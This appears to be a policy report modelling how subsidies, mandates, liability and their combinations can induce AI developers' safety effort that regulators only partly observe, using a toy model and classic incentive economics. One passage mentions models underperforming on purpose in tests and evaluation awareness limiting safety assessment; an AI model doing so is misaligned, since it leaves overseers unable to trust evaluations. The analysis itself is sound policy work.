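# Subsidies, mandates and their combinations for inducing AI safety effort that regulators cannot fully observe

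## Safety effort that a regulator can only partly see

The two main ways a government can get a company to take more care than it otherwise would are to pay for that care with a subsidy or require it with a mandate. Both are fairly simple to run when officials can see what the company does, such as whether a factory has a filter on its chimney. They are harder to apply to developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because a regulator sees only some of what keeps an AI system from doing harm. Much of it happens inside the company, in decisions about how hard to look for problems and what to do about the ones found. If the government subsidizes or mandates the part the regulator can see, the developer may do more of that part and either less or more of the rest.

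The companies that build frontier AI are few and rich. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* uses "frontier" for general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones, and the firms that build them include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Computing power ("compute") is its largest expense, and most of the trade-offs below are about who gets to use the chips.

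### What safety effort consists of

Safety effort is anything a developer does or gives up to make harm from its AI systems less likely, such as spending money, compute and staff time, taking care, or accepting delays. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic and so has an interest in the subject, describes this effort in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and how the developer tests them. In his account, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully it is trained, how well its developers can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

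Some safety effort requires compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a developer's chips among three competing uses: research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and service to paying customers. His starting scenario gives these 50, 5 and 45 percent, figures that are assumed rather than measured. For comparison, Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured at that point, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems (getting them to pursue the goals their makers intend).

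Developers can also put time and staff into safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

### Why developers supply too little of it

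Most of the harm from an AI system would fall on people other than its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people using AI systems to make intimate images of others without their consent. The developer records no financial loss from the harm to the victim. Its incentive to put effort into safety weakens further when harm is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace to its source, and many AI harms are all three.

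Caution also gives rivals an advantage. Mathur relays Amodei's point that six weeks is a long time in an industry where only a few months separate the leading American companies. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports, from Anthropic's share prospectus, that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model earns most of its money while it is new, losing six weeks to a competitor is expensive. Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", but this is poor evidence of how large the loss would be, because companies going public list every risk they can. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a commitment to let outside evaluators into the company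 whatever its rivals do, but to slow development only if the whole industry slows.

Safety work also produces knowledge that other companies can use. A company that reads about a new way of detecting deception in a model benefits as much as the company that paid to develop it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, describe the result as free riding. Each developer bears the cost of its own safety measures while others share the benefits, so each can wait for the others to pay. They note that advances in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) tend to influence practice across the field, even where patents or secrecy delay their spread.

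Developers keep part of the benefit of their own safety effort. A company that releases a dangerous system can lose its users' trust, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledges that over the long run this could outweigh the short-run pressure to hurry. Business customers may also pay for safety. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on someone else's AI bear costs when it misbehaves, so the provider of a safer system can charge them more for access. Nobody knows how large a share of the benefit developers keep. The 2025 report found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and its case for underinvestment rests on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

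### What an outsider can check

Compute is the easiest thing to verify because chips are physical, countable and concentrated in large data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it feasible, now or soon, to verify how much compute a developer has and how the developer divides it between training and running models.

Several developers have published frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Anyone can read these frameworks, but reading them doesn't show whether a company follows its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence on how consistently developers apply such practices, partly because so few incidents are reported.

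An auditor can confirm that a test took place and that the developer followed the stated procedure, but it is much harder to tell whether the test was any good. Two companies might both report that their model failed to help with a biological weapon, when one ran a stock list of questions over a weekend and the other gave specialists two months to try to elicit the ability. Their reports may look the same. Even the developer may be unsure what it has learned, because many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to measure, and models in experiments have sometimes performed below their real ability when tested. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, as quoted in Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*, that a model's awareness that it is being evaluated significantly limits the company's ability to assess its safety.

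Readiness to act on a bad result is harder still to check, since it may become visible only when such a result arrives. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The removal was public, but even the day before, no outsider could have said whether the company would keep the promise once doing so became expensive.

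Visible effort is the part of safety effort that an outsider can check well enough to pay for or require. The rest is hidden effort, such as how seriously a company designs a test or acts on the results. How much is visible depends on the outsider's access. Amodei wants evaluators with employee-like access to work inside every frontier company. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they could enter the company's offices and systems, read its internal risk assessments and publish what they find. These evaluators would see a good deal that is now hidden, but they would still have to judge how hard a team had tried.

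### Why safety research is hard to tell from capability research

A regulator who can count chips exactly may still not know what they are used for. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something its user did not want, but it also makes the model a better product. Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement and point out that some safety measures advance capabilities, while others require advanced capabilities.

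The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives two reasons why a regulator would struggle to distinguish safety research from other research. The developer knows more about its research than the regulator does. Much of the ambiguity is also real, because most projects will probably be a mixture, and even a perfectly informed official would have to make a judgement call. The second problem seems harder to solve, since more auditors can narrow the gap in knowledge but cannot remove this ambiguity. Any payment or rule tied to "safety research" therefore invites relabelling, in which a company reports ordinary spending as safety spending to collect a subsidy or meet a mandate. Some proposals try to avoid this problem, including the AI Futures Project's safety compute floor, which would require developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to published safety research.

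### The problem and the instruments

Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, in which a party takes too little care because others bear part of the harm and cannot observe the care. For example, a developer might release a model after a shallow search for dangerous abilities because it knows that strangers would suffer from a mistake and that no regulator could tell a shallow search from a deep one. If outsiders could observe the care, a government could simply order the right amount.

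A subsidy is public money that lowers the cost of safety effort, whether as a grant, a tax credit or free compute. For example, a government might give developers free time on a public supercomputer for interpretability research. Because a subsidy pays for inputs, it can only reward effort that the regulator can observe. An outcome-based payment depends on a measured safety result instead of on spending. An example is a prize for any developer whose model withstands 200 hours of attempts by an independent team to break its safeguards. The developer can choose how to achieve the result, so the payment also rewards hidden effort, provided that the measurement is honest and the result reflects the effort.

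A mandate is a legal duty to meet a standard, enforced by penalties. For example, a law could require every developer to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it, and fine those that skip the test. Theorists often reduce a mandate to a single number. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models regulation as a minimum level of safety investment that a company must meet. Mandates differ from subsidies most plainly in who pays. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* notes that audits and fines need no extra public funds but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which may slow its adoption, whereas subsidies raise both safety investment and profits at the taxpayer's expense.

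Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. If a model broke into a hospital's computers, a court might order its developer to compensate the hospital and its patients. Anthropic tells investors that it could face lawsuits over harm that its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In principle liability is attractive here because nobody has to observe the effort: a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to take care where no one is looking. In practice somebody has to prove who caused the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little sign that the major developers are judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court would award. It does doubt that courts would hold them liable for various harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because causation would be so difficult to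 establish. (A true catastrophe would exceed any company's assets, however rich it is.)

A package is two or more of these instruments applied to the same developers at the same time. For example, a regulator might provide free compute for safety testing and also legally require developers to run the tests and publish the results.

### A small model

A toy model helps to keep track of what each instrument does. The model is original to this report, and its numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not empirical estimates.

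One developer chooses an amount of visible effort, v, and an amount of hidden effort, h. The regulator sees v perfectly and h not at all. Together the two efforts avoid harm worth v + h to society. The developer gains only a fraction a of that, through its reputation, the fees of safety-minded customers and the lawsuits it escapes. Let a = 0.2. The effort costs the developer

v²/2 + h²/2 + gvh.

The squared terms make the first precautions cheap and each later one more expensive. The last term makes the cost of each effort depend on the other. If g is positive, more v makes h more expensive because the two compete for the same staff. Engineers preparing documents for the regulator have less time to look for flaws. If g is negative, each effort makes the other cheaper, as when a logging system built for an audit also helps the safety team find problems that nobody asked about. The model has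 a sensible solution only if g is between −1 and 1. We use g = 0.5.

With no policy, the developer chooses v and h to make a(v + h) minus the cost as large as it can. One more small unit of visible effort costs it v + gh and brings in a, so it goes on adding visible effort until the two are equal. The same holds for hidden effort:

v + gh = a and h + gv = a.

The two conditions are symmetric, so v = h and v(1 + g) = a. This gives v = h = 0.2/1.5 = 0.133. The avoided harm is 0.267 and the cost is 0.0089 + 0.0089 + 0.0089 = 0.027, so the net benefit to society is 0.24.

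The social optimum counts all of the avoided harm, so 1 replaces a in both conditions. This gives v = h = 1/1.5 = 0.667. The avoided harm is 1.333, the cost is 0.222 + 0.222 + 0.222 = 0.667, and the net benefit is 0.667.

| | No policy | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Visible effort v | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| Hidden effort h | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| Avoided harm | 0.267 | 1.333 |
| Cost of effort | 0.027 | 0.667 |
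| Society's net benefit | 0.24 | 0.667 |
| Developer's own gain | 0.027 | −0.4 |

The developer supplies a fifth of the best amount of effort, and society gets 36 percent of the possible net benefit. The second share is larger because the cheapest precautions come first and the developer takes those anyway. In the last row, the developer's own gain falls from slightly above zero to −0.4 at the optimum, so a company acting for profit will not supply the best amount of effort unless someone pays or compels it to.

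The model omits rivals, capability research and the cost of raising taxes. It also treats a unit of hidden effort as equal in value to a unit of visible effort, which may well overstate the relative value of visible effort for AI. The value of g does not change the proportional shortfall. At g = −0.5, the developer would choose 0.4 of each effort and the social optimum would be 2, so the developer would again provide a fifth of the optimum. The sign of g starts to matter when a government acts to raise v and has no way to act on h.

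## What a subsidy or a mandate does on its own when some effort is hidden

Economists have already analyzed this problem for employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought the money would make teachers work harder. Opponents thought teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. A reward can do both, because it affects how hard people work and which tasks they work on.

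### Rewarding one task when another is hidden

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer wants several kinds of effort from a worker, who chooses all of them at once. The employer sees only signals of these efforts, some more accurate than others, and pays in proportion to the signals. Suppose that a school can measure the teaching of basic skills (task 1) exactly and the teaching of higher-order thinking (task 2) not at all. The best reward for each unit of task 1 is then

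B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of each task. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of basic teaching raises the cost of the next thinking lesson, and C₂₂ is how much that cost rises with each thinking lesson the teacher gives. The teacher therefore drops C₁₂/C₂₂ thinking lessons for each extra unit of basic teaching. The school should pay the value of the basic teaching minus the value of the thinking lessons it displaces.

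The reward should be smaller than the basic teaching is worth if the two tasks compete for the teacher's time (C₁₂ is positive), and larger if each task makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). If the teacher dislikes risk, noisy test scores reduce the reward further but do not change its sign.

The best reward can also be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom take the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure his punctuality but not his attention to detail. The job is worth nothing without attention to detail, and the builder has to divide his hours between detail and speed. Any bonus for finishing on time makes him put all his hours into speed, so the owner does best to pay a fixed price and rely on whatever care he takes of his own accord.

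Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their argument does not depend on risk aversion, so it matters little that a company can bear risk much better than a teacher can. The argument requires only that the worker (or company) supplies some hidden effort without being paid for it, and that the cost of hidden effort changes with the amount of visible effort.

### The result in numbers

The toy model from the previous section has both features. The developer gains 0.2 from each unit of visible effort v and hidden effort h, and g sets how much each effort adds to the cost of the other. A subsidy of 0.2 for each unit of v raises the developer's gain from visible effort to 0.4 and leaves its gain from hidden effort unchanged:

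v + gh = 0.4 and h + gv = 0.2.

With g = 0.5, the two efforts compete. Visible effort v triples from 0.133 to 0.4, and hidden effort h falls to 0. The avoided harm still rises from 0.267 to 0.4, and society's net benefit rises from 0.24 to 0.32 before counting the cost of raising the money.

With g = −0.5, the developer puts in 0.4 of each effort before the subsidy. The same subsidy raises v to 0.667 and h to 0.533, although the government pays nothing for h. The net benefit rises from 0.72 to 1.01, a gain more than three times as large as the same payment per unit of v produced when the efforts competed.

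This follows from the second equation, which rearranges to h = 0.2 − gv. Each extra unit of visible effort therefore reduces hidden effort by g units, or increases it by |g| units if g is negative. Here g corresponds to the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ in the teachers' formula.

The gain at g = 0.5 depends on treating the two kinds of effort as equally valuable. Suppose instead that a unit of hidden effort avoids k times as much harm as a unit of visible effort, while the developer still gains 0.2 from either. The subsidy then lowers society's net benefit if k is above 1.6, and increases the harm itself if k is above 2. Ratios that high are plausible for AI. A standard list of test questions may find very little of what a determined specialist would find, and the subsidy would pay for the list while leading the developer to cut back on the specialist's work.

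Sometimes a weak policy is worse than either a strong one or none. At k = 2.5, the net benefit is 0.44 with no policy, 0.32 when the government raises v to 0.4, and 0.50 when it raises v to 1. Hidden effort has fallen to zero by the time v reaches 0.4, so further visible effort only adds to the net benefit. A real company's hidden effort probably would not fall all the way to zero, so this result is only a reason to watch for the pattern.

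The sign of g probably varies across kinds of visible effort, so a regulator can favour the kinds that help the hidden work, such as better testing tools, over paperwork. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest two remedies that don't require measuring the hidden task. One is to restrict whatever competes with it, as employers do when they limit outside work. The other is job design: an employer gives the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that rewarding the measured tasks cannot draw effort from the others. A developer could likewise keep its compliance staff separate from the people who search for dangerous abilities, though this would work less well if both teams shared a budget.

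### The same effort at someone else's expense

Now suppose the government pays nothing and orders the developer to supply at least 0.4 of visible effort. The developer supplies exactly 0.4, because supplying more would reduce its payoff. It then chooses h = 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. The subsidy produced the same levels of visible and hidden effort. A mandate crowds out hidden effort just as a subsidy does, because the visible task takes up time in both cases.

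In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman considers a planner who can either set a price for something and let producers respond, or order a quantity of it. If the planner knows all the costs and benefits, each price has a matching quantity that leads to the same result. A per-unit subsidy sets a price and a mandate sets a quantity, so a planner with that knowledge could use either to get the same result.

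The instruments differ in who pays. Under the mandate, the developer's gain falls from 0.027 to zero. Under the subsidy, it rises to 0.08, which is also the amount the government pays. A third of that money pays for the 0.133 of visible effort that the developer would have made anyway. Driesen and Popp (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Subsidies*, call such spending non-additional. They cite an estimate that about half of the households the Mexican government paid to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners would have replaced them without the money.

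Taxes also discourage some work and investment, and Driesen and Popp argue that any assessment of a subsidy must include this loss. The cost of public funds is the economic loss from raising one unit of revenue, beyond the unit itself. Let it be 0.3, again chosen for illustration. The table shows the effect of this cost when g = 0.5 and hidden effort is again worth as much as visible effort.

| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Public spending | Society's net benefit | Developer's own gain |
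|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.027 |
| Subsidy of 0.2 per unit | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Mandate of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Best subsidy (0.46 per unit) | 0.66 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Best mandate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.3 |

The best mandate sets v = 1 and achieves a net benefit of 0.50, three quarters of the social optimum of 0.667. A subsidy could also raise v to 1, but the government would have to pay 0.8 per unit, and the loss from taxation would cut the net benefit to 0.26. The government does better with a subsidy that raises v only to 0.66, which gives a net benefit of 0.35.

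The mandate gets its lead by leaving the developer worse off. The developer's own gain is 0.327 lower than with no policy, and the model assumes that the developer stays and complies. A real developer faces a participation constraint, meaning that it would leave the market or the jurisdiction if the rule cost it more than the rest of its business earned. The mandate would then secure no safety effort from it.

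### Costs that differ or that nobody knows

A regulator does not know what safety effort costs each developer, so a subsidy can get the same visible effort at a lower total cost than a mandate. Suppose two developers both have g = 0.5. Each unit of visible effort costs one of them 0.2 less than in the model so far and the other 0.2 more, but the regulator cannot tell which is which. If it orders v = 1 from both, it gets two units of visible effort at a total cost of 1.00. If it instead offers both a subsidy of 0.8 per unit, the lower-cost developer supplies 1.2 units and the other supplies 0.8. The total is still two units, but the cost falls to 0.96 because the lower-cost developer does more of the work.

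Weitzman derives a general formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity when costs are uncertain:

Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as output grows. B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes, and it is zero or negative because each extra unit is usually worth less than the last. A price is better when Δ is positive, which happens when costs are more sharply curved than benefits. In the example, σ² = 0.04, C″ = 1 and B″ = 0, so Δ is 0.02 per developer, which matches the saving of 0.04 for two developers.

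Several of Weitzman's further points favour setting quantities, and they seem to fit frontier AI fairly well. When benefits bend sharply at some level, a small miss does great damage, so the planner should order the amount directly. His examples include the level of defence that just neutralizes an opponent's offence. Protection against model theft may be similar, since safeguards that stop most of a determined attacker's methods may be worth little more than no safeguards.

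The advantage of prices also grows with the number of producers whose costs vary independently, and it shrinks when their costs move together. There are few frontier developers, and they use similar methods and chips.

Weitzman adds in a footnote that quantity controls work better than prices when high costs tend to coincide with high benefits, because a price makes producers cut back when their output is worth most. The most capable models are plausibly the hardest to test and the ones that most need testing. In another footnote, he observes that prices may start at a great disadvantage where output is difficult to measure on a continuous scale but easy to check on a pass-or-fail basis. An auditor who can confirm that a test took place but not how much effort went into it is in a similar position.

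Even where prices are better, the argument supports prices in general, not just subsidies. In the two-developer example, the subsidy saves 0.04 in costs but requires 1.6 in public spending. Each unit of that spending causes a loss of 0.3, for a total loss of 0.48. A mandate with a proportional penalty avoids this loss. The regulator could require 1.2 units and fine each developer 0.8 for every unit it falls short. Both developers would choose the same efforts as under the subsidy, and the government would collect money instead of spending it.

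### Relabelling and missed inspections

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator observes visible effort perfectly. In practice, companies can relabel other work as safety work, and people whose pay depends on a measure sometimes manipulate it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students the answers to a statewide basic skills test to improve her own rating. They note that when manipulation wastes resources, the best reward balances encouraging real work against discouraging manipulation.

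In the toy model, relabelling wastes public money under a subsidy and reduces safety under a mandate. Suppose the developer can pass off r units of ordinary work as visible effort, at a cost to itself of r²/2 in paperwork and risk of exposure. Under the subsidy of 0.2, it claims 0.2 fake units, but its real visible effort stays at 0.4 because each real unit still earns the full payment. The public bill rises by half, from 0.08 to 0.12. Under the mandate of 0.4, the developer only needs to appear to comply, so it combines 0.286 units of real effort with 0.114 of fake effort. Hidden effort recovers slightly, to 0.057, because less real compliance work competes with it.

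Driesen and Popp describe a similar asymmetry in climate policy. When a polluter meets its limit by buying credits for a reduction that would have happened anyway, the atmosphere loses. When a government subsidizes such a reduction, only the taxpayer does. (The comparison holds for an open-ended subsidy. If the budget is fixed, fake claims crowd out real ones and safety suffers there too.)

The two instruments also differ when the regulator does not inspect every case. A developer gains 0.027 by ignoring the mandate of 0.4, so any fine above 0.027 deters it if the regulator catches every violation. If the regulator inspects only one case in ten, the fine must exceed 0.27. For the mandate of v = 1, the fine must exceed 0.327 with full detection and 3.27 with one inspection in ten. A law with a low cap on fines can therefore enforce a modest standard but fail to enforce a demanding one.

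A reward must grow in the same way when the regulator checks only some of the claims, but it puts the risk on those who comply rather than on those who break the rule. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (2013), illustrate this with a builder who earns $100 for finishing on time and $91 for finishing late. The client can offer $100 with a $9 penalty for lateness or $91 with a $9 bonus for punctuality, and the two contracts are identical if she always checks. If she checks only one time in ten, the penalty or bonus must rise to $90. A punctual builder then receives $100 for certain under the penalty contract, but under the bonus contract he receives $181 if she checks and $91 if she does not.

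Penalties have another advantage for a regulator with few resources. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010), in *Carrots, Sticks, and the Multiplication Effect*, observe that a threat can be reused when people comply, whereas each act of compliance uses up a reward. An agency with the resources for only one major court case could use the threat of it to discipline five developers at once. The effect disappears if the developers can coordinate, because five companies that all ignore a rule together know that the agency can pursue only one of them. It is therefore unreliable in an industry with a handful of leading firms.

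### The case for rewards and the reply

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci agree that penalties are superior in simple settings, where the lawmaker knows what to ask and asks the same of everyone, but they argue that rewards are better in two other situations. In the first, the lawmaker cannot tell what to demand of each person. For example, most people can't compose a good song and the government doesn't know who can, so it could not sensibly fine everyone who fails to write one. Copyright instead rewards the few who do. In the second, the lawmaker needs far more from some people than from others. A penalty would then impoverish the people who bear the burden, while a reward would compensate them.

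The first situation describes a good part of safety research. A regulator can require every developer to test whether its models help with cyberattacks before release, but it cannot reasonably require a particular company to discover how to detect deception in a model by next spring, because fining the companies that failed would punish most of them for something they had no way of doing. A prize or a grant suits that kind of work better. Driesen and Popp add that subsidies are good at steering innovation towards technologies that are still expensive. They cite evidence that solar subsidies raised demand for solar power by 78 percent between 2010 and 2015, and that more than half of the increase came about because the subsidies induced innovation that lowered costs.

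De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci assume that raising taxes to pay for rewards costs nothing extra, which makes rewards look better than they are. They also assume that nobody can leave, which does the same for penalties. As the table shows, the first assumption can change the answer a good deal, and the second may matter as much for companies that can move.

Rewards can also attract firms to the activity that causes the harm. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci report this as a standard finding about pollution, where payments for cleaner equipment put money into a dirty industry and may bring in more polluters in the long run. In the toy model, the subsidy of 0.2 raises a developer's gain by 0.053, which would draw in a firm that was just short of breaking even. If that firm's models added more risk than its visible effort removed, the subsidy would make the public less safe. This worry seems fairly small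 at the frontier, because a safety grant is minor next to computing bills like Anthropic's. It is more serious for smaller developers and for large gifts of compute, which a company can put to other uses.

Galle (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Carrots*, raises a further objection about bargaining. Taxing someone a dollar for doing harm and paying them a dollar to refrain give the same incentive at the moment of choice, but they affect earlier behaviour differently. If a government is known to pay for good behaviour in important and closely contested cases, those who cause harm can gain by raising the stakes, either by doing more harm or by withholding something useful. Galle compares meeting such demands to giving in to blackmail. He also expects politicians to choose rewards too often, because a penalty takes money from a concentrated group that will fight it and spreads the benefit thinly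 over everyone else.

Galle acknowledges that rewards are better in some circumstances. His objection is weaker when the payment is for a discovery the company had not yet made and so could not have withheld. It is strongest for routine precautions, because a developer that expects the government to start paying for pre-release tests next year has a reason to delay building its own testing team until then.

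## Conditions under which a combination does better than either alone

A second instrument helps when it acts on a problem that the first does not address. The economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments. If the only problem were that AI developers took too little care, and the regulator could observe all of that care, a single subsidy or mandate would be enough.

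Frontier AI presents several problems at once: some safety effort is hidden, companies can leave, public money is costly, and victims may never get compensation. Bennear and Stavins (2007), in *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments*, describe two kinds of case in which several instruments can be the best available policy. In one, a market fails in more than one way and the government can correct only some of the failures at a time. In the other, a constraint the government cannot remove, often political, rules out the ideal policy. They warn that these cases do not justify every package in use. Levinson writes that packages are the norm in climate regulation, but a package's popularity is poor evidence that it works.

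### A floor under visible effort and an incentive on results

In the toy model, the best mandate drove hidden effort to zero, whereas liability rewards both visible and hidden effort. Suppose liability raises the developer's share of the avoided harm, a, from 0.2 to 0.6, with g = 0.5 as before, and the developer cannot leave. It then chooses v = h = 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The avoided harm is 0.8 and the effort costs 0.24, so society's net benefit is 0.56, compared with 0.50 under the best mandate alone.

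Now add a floor under visible effort. The developer supplies exactly the floor, v, and then chooses h = 0.6 − 0.5v. Putting this into society's net benefit gives

0.42 + 0.5v − 0.375v²,

which is largest at v = 0.667. Hidden effort is then 0.267 and the net benefit is 0.587. Compared with liability alone, the floor adds 0.267 of visible effort and displaces half as much hidden effort.

When combined with liability, the best floor on visible effort is lower than v = 1, the best mandate alone. Without liability, there is no hidden effort to displace, so the regulator can raise visible effort all the way to 1. Once liability is added, each additional unit of visible effort displaces half a unit of useful hidden effort.

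The package gains only 0.027 over liability alone, and the gain depends on how strong the liability is. The package does better than either instrument alone only if liability raises the developer's share of the harm above 0.42 but below 1. If the developer bore all of the harm (a = 1), it would choose the right amount of both efforts without the floor. If its share were 0.42 or less, the best policy would be the plain mandate of v = 1, which would take up so much of the developer's time that liability this weak could not induce any hidden effort.

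A government could create the same incentive with an outcome-based payment of 0.4 per unit of avoided harm, on top of the 0.2 that the developer gains anyway. Combined with the floor, this payment would cost 0.373 in public money. If each unit of public money again causes a loss of 0.3, the package is worth only 0.475, less than the mandate alone. The government would do better to pay only for avoided harm beyond the 0.667 that the floor already secures. The developer then makes the same choices, public spending falls to 0.107, and the package is worth 0.555.

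### Keeping a developer that could leave

A different package helps when a demanding rule would drive the developer away. This example again uses a = 0.2 and assumes that the developer moves out of the regulator's reach if its own gain falls below zero, in which case society's net benefit is zero. A mandate alone can then demand at most v = 0.4, which gives society a net benefit of 0.32.

The regulator can demand more if it also pays the developer a fixed sum for staying and complying. The smallest sum that keeps the developer is its loss from the mandate, v²/2 − 0.2v. After subtracting the cost of raising this money, society's net benefit is

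1.06v − 0.65v².

The best mandate is therefore v = 0.815, with a payment of 0.169.

| | Visible effort | Public spending | Developer's own gain | Society's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Per-unit subsidy alone | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Mandate with a fixed payment | 0.815 | 0.169 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Voluntary grant for v = 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.196 | 0.027 | 0.42 |

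The package gets more visible effort than the per-unit subsidy for little more than half the money. A per-unit subsidy has to be high enough to make the last and most expensive unit worthwhile, and it pays the same rate for the cheaper units before it, which leaves the developer with a surplus of 0.22. The mandate lets the government specify the amount of effort and pay only its total cost.

The last row of the table shows that most of the improvement comes from paying one sum for the whole job instead of a rate for each unit, and less of it from the mandate. A government could offer an all-or-nothing grant with no legal duty behind it. The developer could then refuse and carry on as before with a gain of 0.027, so the grant would have to be larger by that amount, but the net benefit would still be 0.42.

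Both arrangements require the regulator to know the developer's costs. If each unit of visible effort cost 0.2 more than the regulator thought, the developer would lose 0.163 under the package and leave. To be sure of keeping such a developer, the regulator would have to pay 0.332. A developer whose costs were 0.2 lower than expected would collect the same sum and keep 0.326 as profit. Companies therefore have a reason to exaggerate their costs and their readiness to move. Galle has a similar worry about paying those who can raise the stakes.

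Counting a departure as zero can also understate the harm, because a developer that moves abroad can still sell its models over the internet and may take fewer precautions than it did before any rule existed. This strengthens the case for paying developers to stay. It is also a reason to apply the mandate to selling in a country instead of having an office there, because a developer could then escape the mandate only by giving up its customers in that country.

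### Taxing the product and subsidizing the care

Sometimes nobody can observe the harmful activity itself. A factory that dumps waste at midnight leaves no invoice, so a government cannot tax the dumping. Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, show how to get the same result as that tax by using transactions that do leave invoices. A familiar example is the bottle deposit, which everyone pays at the shop and gets back on returning the bottle, so only people who throw their bottles away end up paying.

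To see why this works, consider a firm that makes its product from a clean input and a dirty input, each costing 1 per unit. A unit of the dirty input does harm worth m to other people. One more unit of the clean input yields q_c more output, and one more unit of the dirty input yields q_d more. The product sells for P. If the government could tax the dirty input at the rate m, a competitive firm would use each input until the value of the extra output matched its cost:

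P × q_c = 1 and P × q_d = 1 + m.

The government cannot impose this tax, so it charges a tax t on each unit of output and pays a subsidy s on each unit of the clean input. The firm now keeps only P − t from each sale:

(P − t) × q_c = 1 − s and (P − t) × q_d = 1.

The aim is to find values of t and s that leave the price and the mix of inputs exactly as the missing tax would have left them. Comparing the two conditions for the dirty input gives t × q_d = m. Comparing the two for the clean input gives t × q_c = s. Therefore

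t = m / q_d and s = m × q_c / q_d.

The output tax charges the firm as though it had produced everything with the dirty input. The subsidy then refunds the tax on whatever the firm produced with the clean input.

An example with invented numbers shows why both the output tax and the subsidy matter. Let output be twice the square root of the product of the two inputs, let m = 3, and let customers always spend the same total on the product. The formulas give an output tax of 1.5 and a subsidy of 0.75. With no policy, the firm sells 1 unit at a price of 1 and uses 0.5 of the dirty input. With the tax and the subsidy, the price is 2, sales are 0.5 and the dirty input falls to 0.125, just as under the missing tax. The subsidy alone also halves the dirty input in each unit of output. But it lowers the price to 0.5, so customers buy twice as much, total use of the dirty input stays at 0.5, and the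 public spending does not reduce harm.

Fullerton and Mohr (2002), in *Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax*, find a similar problem in three earlier proposals to subsidize clean behaviour. One proposal was to subsidize legal disposal of toxic waste. Its computer model has 10,000 firms that differ only in how easily they can dump waste without getting caught. Fullerton and Mohr add a tax on the firms' output.

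| | No policy | Subsidy alone | Same subsidy with output tax | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy, share of disposal cost | 0 | 35% | 35% | 64% |
| Output tax | 0 | 0 | 110% | 180% |
| Illegal waste (barrels) | 2,241 | 1,307 | 623 | 0 |
| Total waste (barrels) | 10,841 | 15,685 | 7,470 | 10,004 |
| Gain over no policy | – | $155,000 | $347,000 | $514,000 |

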